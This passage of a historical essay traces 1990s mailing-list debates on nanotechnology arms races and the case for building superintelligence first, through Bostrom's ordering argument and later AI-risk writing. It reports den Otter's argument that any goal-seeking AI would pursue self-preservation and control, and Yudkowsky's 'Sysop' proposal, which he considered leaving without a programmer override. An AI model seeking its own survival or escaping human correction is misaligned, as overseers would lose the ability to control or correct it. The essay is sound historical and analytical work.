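Carl Feynman, who worked in software, thought both camps had the engineering wrong. He expected machines to progress through several materials rather than jump suddenly to diamondoid. He wrote on 27 August that life already has a "nylonoid" technology, since protein is chemically similar to nylon and about as stiff. A stiffer assembler can place parts more precisely and handle more tightly bonded materials, which are themselves stiffer. So nylonoid machines would build "kevlaroid" ones, made of less flexible chains, and those would build "quartzoid" machines from cross-linked ceramics in solution. "Sapphireoid" machines would follow, made mostly of aluminium oxide and assembled in a vacuum, and finally diamondoid ones. Feynman thought each step would take thousands of "genius-years" (years of work by good scientists and engineers), so the world would have years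 of experience fighting with the earlier kinds of weapons before anybody had diamondoid ones.

Bostrom asked why an assembler should take so long to develop when Drexler had already produced some good designs. Feynman gave three reasons. First, the simplest known self-reproducing organism, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, carries about a million bits of information, roughly as much as a car or a medium-sized program, and the first program of that size he knew of, IBM's OS/360, had taken 5,000 man-years. Second, designs would still need testing after simulation, because real systems always behave in unexpected ways. Third, Drexler and Ralph Merkle, whom he considered very clever, had worked for years and designed some bearings, a transmission, a logic circuit and a positioning platform. At that rate, he wrote, a complete assembler would take about a millennium.

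Bostrom objected that cars and bacteria are highly optimised, while a first replicator need only work. He gave the example of Conway's Life, a simple mathematical world of cells on a grid, in which people had built a universal computer by combining identical parts into larger identical parts. The computer was very big, but building it took far less than a thousand genius-years. Forste pointed out that a crude replicator may be easy to build, but it should also be easy to beat. To threaten an army it would have to be highly optimised, and that would again take Feynman's thousands of years.

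Clemmensen questioned whether the estimate of thousands of years would hold. Sequencing a DNA string of 50 or 100 bases had once taken years of labour, but by 1997 a technician could sequence 100 bases in an hour. He argued that once the first nanotechnology tools existed, progress would depend mainly on software.

Feynman also doubted that a leader could stay ahead. He argued that it would have to sell products or extort money to pay for the next generation of the technology, and that the world would notice either. Everyone else would then "work like crazy to catch up", just as companies other than Ford make cars. Bostrom answered that the leader could sell products without revealing how it made them, or use better computers in secret, and that it would work like crazy too. Forste thought open science would at least keep pace with secret research unless governments spent heavily on the secret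 work. He offered this as one more reason to shrink the public sector.

Feynman also did not see what a conqueror would gain. He argued that nanotechnology would make everything cheaper, not just conquest. Anyone who wanted raw materials could go to the asteroid belt, and anyone who wanted land could build a space colony instead of ruling scorched earth. Bostrom told him to forget about the Earth, because half the universe was at stake, along with the chance to remove an enemy who might one day destroy you. A government that thought in those terms might well attack, but Feynman was describing the governments that existed. Bostrom granted that their nuclear weapons would still deter to some extent in the early stages.

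The disagreement was about whether a leader could finish a conquest before its rivals caught up. A lead of a few months would be ample if conquest took days, as Yudkowsky believed, but worth little if it took years. Feynman expected gradual development, which would give rivals time to copy each stage and prepare for the next. But Bostrom had asked what would happen if superintelligence came before nanotechnology, or early in its development, and did a thousand genius-years of work in a short time. The molecular tools would then be the only source of delay, and nanotechnology would mature almost instantly. "I entirely agree," Feynman wrote, so his expectation of years of warning depended on humans doing the engineering. Bostrom asked him how likely he thought the superintelligence scenario was.

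### Gubrud's arms race

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland thought that several states would probably get molecular manufacturing at about the same time, and that they could not then coexist safely. He set out this view in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), written for the Foresight Institute's fifth nanotechnology conference.

He doubted that any country would win a decisive lead. In 1997 no country was close enough to building assemblers to be ahead. He expected a race to begin when assemblers seemed perhaps five years away, and states with less money would not be far behind, since the cost of developing assemblers falls steeply for those who wait. A winner would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose its order on the world. He did not think the politicians of a democracy would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal without provocation.

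Having several nanopowers would be dangerous because weapons factories that copy themselves would turn a small head start into a large advantage. If the factories doubled in number every fifteen minutes, which Gubrud considered possible, a state that started fifteen minutes late would have half as many as its rival. After an hour's delay it would be behind by sixteen to one, and after three hours by 4,096 to one. The leader would have a reason to strike at once, because the gap would last only until both sides ran short of matter or energy, perhaps within hours.

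If both sides finish the build-up, they still have reasons to strike first. Gubrud imagined oceans and near-Earth space full of small hostile machines lying close together. An attacker can order all its machines to fire at once, while the victim's warning can travel no faster than light. As the machines multiply, the distance between enemies shrinks, and so does the time to respond. Missile submarines had steadied both sides during the Cold War because they could hide, but nothing that large could hide in a sea full of sensors.

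Gubrud's argument supports Bostrom's suspicion that Finney's war zones would be unstable, and gives the explanation Bostrom lacked. It does not support Bostrom's expectation that the first power would win. Gubrud thought it implausible that any nation would ever have so large an advantage, but argued that the fear that one might would be enough to start the race. His remedy was a single international security system, which nations would build by agreement while keeping their own local laws. Inspectors would not need to find every replicator, because the greatest threat is the sheer mass of weapons, and states can let one another check that nobody is amassing them. He admitted that such arrangements would tend to collapse if nations kept threatening each other with force.

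### Joy's call to give it up

The subject reached a far larger public in April 2000, when *Wired* published Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy (2000) proposed that humanity stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit its pursuit of the knowledge behind them, which he called relinquishment. He was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so critics could not easily dismiss him as hostile to technology.

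Joy's fear was close to Bostrom's. He argued that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves, and that none would require rare materials or large facilities, so knowledge alone would let small groups kill on a huge scale. He rejected Drexler's shield because he thought nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere it was meant to protect, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He cited the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons, and the 1972 treaty that followed, as a precedent for giving up a weapon. The precedent is mixed, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly continued its own programme.

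Joy conceded that checking compliance would be harder than for nuclear weapons, because companies would be developing these technologies for ordinary markets. It would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy, and scientists willing to inform on their employers.

On 13 March, Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, told the list about Joy's article, calling it thoughtful and "quite anti-extropian". Smith warned that most people would share Joy's wish to prevent the end of humanity. One member replied that day that the end of "humanity as we know it" was not the same as the end of all intelligence. The member added that Extropians would not support gray goo, but some would not mind if robots made by humans replaced humanity. Another, John, called Joy's views "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and was sad to find them in the heart of Silicon Valley. More, who had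 not yet read the article, offered to pass on questions and criticisms through a private email list that included Joy.

More replied in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large benefits, when they had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only responsible people gave them up, he argued, irresponsible people would be left with the power. He also argued that relinquishment would condemn billions to diseases that these technologies might cure. He accepted narrower limits, such as Drexler's machines that stop working without a rare ingredient, but wanted open societies to develop the technology faster so that they could defend themselves. He also wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not necessarily be the most ethical choice. The institute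 issued a press release on 18 May.

Sandberg's old objection returned in June, when *Article critiquing Bill Joy* (2000) passed on a published critique to the list. According to the critique, bans on research would need a global police state "even to fail plausibly". *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) reported, with disappointment, that the magazine had printed the views of 85 readers and that most were favourable to Joy. One of them, the novelist Vernor Vinge, thought it was probably bad to relinquish anything if the enforcers had to keep it. His remark points to the main difficulty with Joy's plan, which is that if inspectors need nanotechnology to find nanotechnology, a ban creates the single nanopower that Bostrom had predicted. In February 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" but that his remedies were unworkable.

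### Atom by atom in 2026

Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, which would have been by 2020, but it did not come. The nearest work is much more modest. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) presented a new way of using the scanning tunneling microscope, which can sense and move single atoms. All sixty authors, including Robert Freitas and Merkle, work with one company, CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa.

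In May 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon crystal, singly and in patterns, and building carbon chains one bond at a time. In June, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* described adding carbon atoms to a silicon surface and removing silicon atoms from it by mechanical positioning. Both are steps toward an assembler, but the simplest replicator Freitas considered plausible would have about 70 million atoms.

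Feynman's forecast of slow progress has held up well. Twenty-nine years after he made it, researchers are still learning the basic operations. He expected each stage to take thousands of person-years, and a team of sixty would need nearly seventeen years to put in one thousand. He also seems to have been right so far that the work would not stay secret, since the company publishes its methods. But the slow pace is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because no government has raced to build the assembler. Gubrud had expected scepticism to keep budgets small until the technology began to produce returns.

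The Ottawa group works directly on silicon and carbon with a microscope, skipping the kevlaroid and quartzoid machines on Feynman's ladder of materials. If that route leads straight to a stiff assembler, the world will not get the years of practice against weaker weapons that Feynman was counting on.

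## The case for building AI before nanotechnology, and its later use

In 1997 Yudkowsky had argued that defences would fail and that one group would end up controlling nanotechnology. By late 1998 his solution was to build a superintelligence first. He wanted AI quickly "to beat the nanotechnologists", because if nuclear war did not come with the year 2000, he expected gray goo a few years later. He would not try to slow nanotechnology down, because he thought that would only put it in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, a Texas company that was trying to build an assembler. He said he might trust himself and two other people with such power, but would trust an AI over any of them.

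Billy Brown, a list member who quoted these lines in his reply, had never found gray goo plausible. He argued that even a fairly specialised assembler would be very hard for humans to design because it would have more components than a space shuttle. Until something broke that bottleneck, progress would come in "baby steps" and no group would get far ahead of the others. Carl Feynman had made much the same argument in 1997, and the same exception applies to both, since a superintelligence might break the bottleneck. Brown also did not trust any single being with unlimited power. He thought people would fare better if a large community of near-equals made the transition together and kept one another in check. Yudkowsky denied that near-equals could restrain one another in any world where a first strike usually succeeds.

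On 5 January 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted in *Major Technologies* that a crisis would come within fifteen years unless somebody managed a "quick kill" in AI. He expected the first uses of nanotechnology to be entirely destructive. Researchers would naively publish their work, and someone would reduce the Earth to goo. Nanotechnology could also supply the computers for a seed AI, an AI that starts below human level and redesigns itself. But a program written for such powerful computers would need months of debugging, and he did not think the world would last that long. He therefore argued that AI had to come first, preferably from an open-source project on the scale of Linux. In the meantime, he wanted nanotechnology researchers to work in threes, take truth tests and, ideally, keep their equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon. He expected the outcome to be settled by 2025.

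Brown answered that the people at the Foresight Institute had thought hard about gray goo. That evening Yudkowsky called active shields "a pipe dream". He allowed that they might cope with accidents, but expected that "military red goo will win every single time". He thought Mark Gubrud's paper on the instability of an arms race was the only thing he had read on the subject that came close to making sense. Brown also thought that a nuclear war would set industry back only a couple of decades, after which people would reach superintelligence anyway. Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would recover from such a war faster than the Internet, which would make the second race harder to win. Despite his doubts, Brown asked where to sign up, because he wanted the project to have a decent chance of staying sane if a truck hit Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, who was nineteen, told him to wait a few years.

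In January Yudkowsky had considered gray goo one of the two most probable ways humanity would end. By 27 November 1999 he no longer worried about it, because he thought any half-sane designer could prevent an accident. He had been reading about the two world wars and now feared "nanowar", reasoning that people fight real wars with every tool they have.

### The Plan to Singularity

In *SITE*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced his plan to the list on New Year's Day. He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than human. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) set 2010 as the target for a seed AI and called 2005 preferable. These dates were his estimates of the deadline for reaching that goal before more destructive technologies arrived, not forecasts.

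To find the deadline, he guessed when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at 2010 or earlier, AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. He then asked how far money and effort could move each date. AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, but he thought it was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up. Uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up, so he ruled it out.

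The AI was to begin as a programming tool. Volunteers would build a free core architecture, companies would adopt it because it made software cheaper to write, and the resulting industry would pay for further progress. He estimated that about $100,000 would be enough to start.

In the appendix on deadlines, he predicted that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world without intervention. He concluded that nobody could afford to be "picky, at all" about what kind of Singularity they got. He cited Gubrud's paper and the list's own "Nanowar discussion" among the arguments that had convinced him. But he admitted that he found it hard to picture the descent into chaos, and that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long each would take. This was a large gap, because the plan's urgency came entirely from its timetable. Nanotechnology did not arrive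 between 2002 and 2020, though he had given it a 95 percent chance of doing so.

He also planned for nanotechnology arriving before AI. In that case, the priority would be to get some people into self-sufficient space stations before any army had nanotechnological weapons. He thought the most effective preparation was to design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance for future computers. It would make up for its stupidity by searching through far more possibilities, as the chess computer Deep Blue had done against Garry Kasparov. If that failed, someone might attach tiny devices to a volunteer's neurons to make a person clever enough to complete the AI. He noted that machines able to work inside a body are much harder to build than weapons that work in the open air, so the weapons would probably come first. A last project would store what people knew about AI somewhere likely to survive a nuclear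 war, possibly Australia.

If nanotechnology came first, cheap molecular computers would let people build a mind by brute-force search, with less understanding of it. Besides bringing its own dangers, nanotechnology might therefore make the AI that followed more dangerous.

The plan led to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which began in July 2000. A later note at the top of the plan calls much of it obsolete. By then, the institute expected to build the seed AI with a private team instead of an open-source industry.

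### The Sysop and den Otter

In March 2000 den Otter, who had wanted small groups to leave Earth in different directions, wrote that space looked like the only way out. He admitted that this would help against nanotechnology but not against AI. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, used the remark to reopen an old argument between them. He proposed a superintelligence that would stand between every other mind and physical reality, and called it a Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. People could upload themselves, become superintelligent and do nearly anything they liked, but each action would pass through the Sysop, which would refuse to carry out attacks on others.

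The next day, Yudkowsky defended the idea as a peace treaty. He asked den Otter to imagine that he and a thousand others had uploaded and gone into space. If defence had an absolute advantage, they would all be safe, but Yudkowsky thought this extraordinarily unlikely. If attack had the advantage, they would fight until one mind owned the solar system. None of them could trust another to keep the peace, so they would end up building a neutral enforcer and might as well build it at the start. He wrote that "offense may win over defense in physical reality, but not in software."

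Suppose *N* equally strong minds can either fight over an amount of matter *M* or divide it equally, and *U* measures how good a life a given amount of matter allows, counting death as zero. Fighting is worth *U*(*M*)/*N* to each of them, and an equal division is worth *U*(*M*/*N*). The division is better whenever a thousand times as much matter brings less than a thousand times as much enjoyment, which Yudkowsky thought obvious. Den Otter agreed that he would rather have a certain six-billionth of the solar system than one chance in six billion of owning it all, but replied that his real rivals were a small elite, not six billion people, and that nothing about the Sysop was certain.

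Den Otter's main complaint was that an AI, unlike other technologies, has a mind of its own. He compared building one to Russian roulette and would try it only in desperate circumstances, such as gray goo already eating the planet. Otherwise he preferred to test uploading on animals, then upload people with the help of "dumb" computers and shoot them into space in separate capsules. He asked who would monitor the Sysop. Yudkowsky said he had considered an override for the programmers, but he thought the social anxiety caused by planning one would do more harm than leaving it out. He wrote that if the Sysop did not turn on people in the first few hours, they would be safe forever. Den Otter pointed out that a few hours might be millions of years of experience for such a mind.

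Yudkowsky and Den Otter agreed about much of the danger. Yudkowsky summarized their shared view by calling AI motivations "a coinflip", meaning that the AIs might be nice or might wipe everybody out. Both believed that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code, and that nobody knew whether such minds would develop their own goals. In his reply on 15 March, Den Otter replaced the passage with "[snip agreement]".

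On 14 March Yudkowsky had tried to settle the matter by estimating the odds. He gave the Sysop at least a 30 percent chance of working and gave any one person at most a 0.1 percent chance of surviving by uploading without it. For the smaller figure, he assumed that only one of a thousand uploads could win. Den Otter asked where the larger one came from. "30% I pulled out of thin air," Yudkowsky replied. Den Otter said it could then be anything, even less than 0.1 percent. Yudkowsky had indeed given no evidence for his guess, but if the 0.1 percent figure was right, the guess would have to be more than 300 times too high for uploading to offer better odds. The assumption of a single winner was also open to dispute, since den Otter thought the uploaded minds might find some clever way to avoid fighting until only one was left.

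Den Otter's better argument was that a mind that wants anything must stay alive to get it, and that survival requires control over its surroundings, so it will treat other intelligent beings as possible threats. Yudkowsky answered that selfishness is a product of evolution, and that an AI was no more likely to favour itself than to favour "some quark somewhere". He also believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind could see which moral decisions were objectively correct. Later writers on AI risk, of whom Yudkowsky became one of the best known, mostly sided with den Otter on self-preservation. They argued that survival and resources are useful for almost any goal, whether or not an AI is selfish.

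### How many people agreed

Yudkowsky said he wanted a consensus among "all major Extropians and organizations", but he did not get one. Two members, sayke and den Otter, preferred mutually assured destruction to a Sysop. Yudkowsky told sayke that mutual destruction would not work for nanotechnology and certainly not for superintelligent minds. Den Otter also suggested building three to ten Sysops that would vote on each decision, like the multiple computers in a passenger jet. Dan Fabulich saw no need to choose between space travel and the seed AI. He said different specialists would work on each, so both projects could go as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky could even build his AI from orbit by radio. Den Otter wanted to curb AI research, though not by law. He suggested that private citizens warn the leading scientists and their funders that the work might wipe out humanity.

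Some members were moving towards Yudkowsky's view that AI should come first. Spike Jones wrote in November 1999 that the idea had sounded absurd to him, but "it grows on one with consideration". Others made fun of it. Burkhead wrote a spoof list for "Gooies", who were to reach their goal through various "ultratechnologies". He was probably mocking the people who were then hurrying towards the Singularity, since "ultratechnology" was one of Yudkowsky's favourite words. Yudkowsky (1999), in *HUMOR*, replied to Burkhead's scepticism with a sketch in which goo from Zyvex has eaten three cities. Yudkowsky argued tirelessly for building AI first and had a few sympathisers, but many members opposed the idea and it was never the list's common view.

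### Bostrom's ordering argument

In March 2000 Yudkowsky had also made a case that did not depend on the Sysop. He wrote that there was a significant chance that AIs would wipe people out, but that people would have to face that chance eventually, and facing it sooner left less time for something else to kill them first. Nick Bostrom turned much the same reasoning into a general policy in *Existential Risks* (2001). He posted a draft to the list on 12 May, after presenting it at a Foresight gathering.

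In the version published in 2002, Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology that is profitable and needs no rare materials, but that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He thought a superintelligence would protect against many threats and could design defences quickly, which would shorten the dangerous wait for shields. Having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, except possibly if it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading humans, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

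He also said more frankly than most that if assemblers came first and shields were not ready, the leading countries would have to stop the technology from spreading. If a state refused to join and persuasion failed, in his view they would have to use force, even before that state had attacked anybody.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, condensed the argument for building AI first into a few lines. Superintelligence may remove the risk from nanotechnology if it comes first and goes well, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, people face both risks, one after the other. He concluded that the best policy was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

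Some invented numbers, purely for illustration, show how the argument works. Let the risk of extinction be *n* = 20 percent from nanotechnology and *a* = 30 percent from AI. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the total risk is 44 percent. If AI comes first and then removes the other danger, the total is 30 percent. Delaying AI could still be worth it if people used the time to make AI safer. The delay wins only if it cuts the AI risk to below

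(*a* − *n*) / (1 − *n*) = 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5 percent.

If nanotechnology is the more dangerous of the two, the formula gives a negative number, which means that even a delay that made AI perfectly safe would not be worth it. Yudkowsky held roughly this view in 1999. But *n* should count only the danger that arrives during the delay. If there is a 10 percent chance that anyone builds an assembler in that time, *n* drops from 20 percent to 2 percent, and the delay is worth it if it lowers the AI risk from 30 percent to about 28.5 percent. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on the forecast that nanotechnology was close, which turned out to be wrong.

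### From AI first to AI last

The value of *a* changed as well. Commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a post in which Yudkowsky admitted that he was not ready to build an AI, Shane Legg warned him that making an AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to win. Yudkowsky replied that other AI builders kept telling him "If you delay, someone else will take the prize!", and that they had not understood even the basic problems. He advised ignoring rivals and "the ticking clock", though he had used the clock as an argument himself ten years earlier. If AI as people now build it carries a 95 percent risk and nanotechnology 20 percent, then by the same formula delay is safer once it lowers the AI risk to just under 94 percent.

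Carl Shulman, commenting on the same post, thought it was not always wrong to reduce precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but that people tend to apply this argument with a bias. Shulman (2011) later examined how an arms race might push states into dangerous AI research, because a lead in AI could bring an overwhelming military advantage. This closely resembles Gubrud's argument about assemblers, but Shulman drew his evidence and theory from the study of nuclear weapons, so the resemblance does not show that he borrowed the idea from the nanotechnology debate.

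A similar caution applies to the debate that Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson held in 2008 over whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the world. Hanson (2008), in *Fund UberTool?*, asked readers to imagine a company whose tools improve one another. He argued that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Bostrom and Feynman had argued over the same question in 1997, but about the first nanopower rather than an AI project. Hanson and Yudkowsky had both belonged to the list, so some influence is likely.

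The influence is explicit in two other cases. Bostrom's 2003 paper cites Drexler on the molecular manufacturing that a superintelligence would probably develop, including weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, wrote that, as he understood it, fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason for founding the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He quoted a 1999 essay in which Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and borrowed Mitchell Porter's phrase "The race between superweapons and superintelligence."

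Garfinkel used the failed forecast as a reason not to defer to Yudkowsky about AI. He admitted that he had deliberately picked bad predictions and that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made this one. Yudkowsky has called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". Garfinkel complained that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly reckoned with his record as a forecaster, though he had explained why he took so long to see the danger of AI.

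Yudkowsky continued to see nanotechnology as something an AI would invent. Garfinkel reports that in the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky thought it at least plausible that economic output could rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week once an AI had developed nanotechnology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares include molecular machines among the means a superintelligence could use against humanity, and they call for an international halt to the race to build one. This reverses the 2000 plan, in which AI was supposed to protect people from molecular machines.

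In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom weighs the risk of AI against the deaths of people now living, most of whom will die of age or disease if nothing changes. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pause briefly before using it fully.
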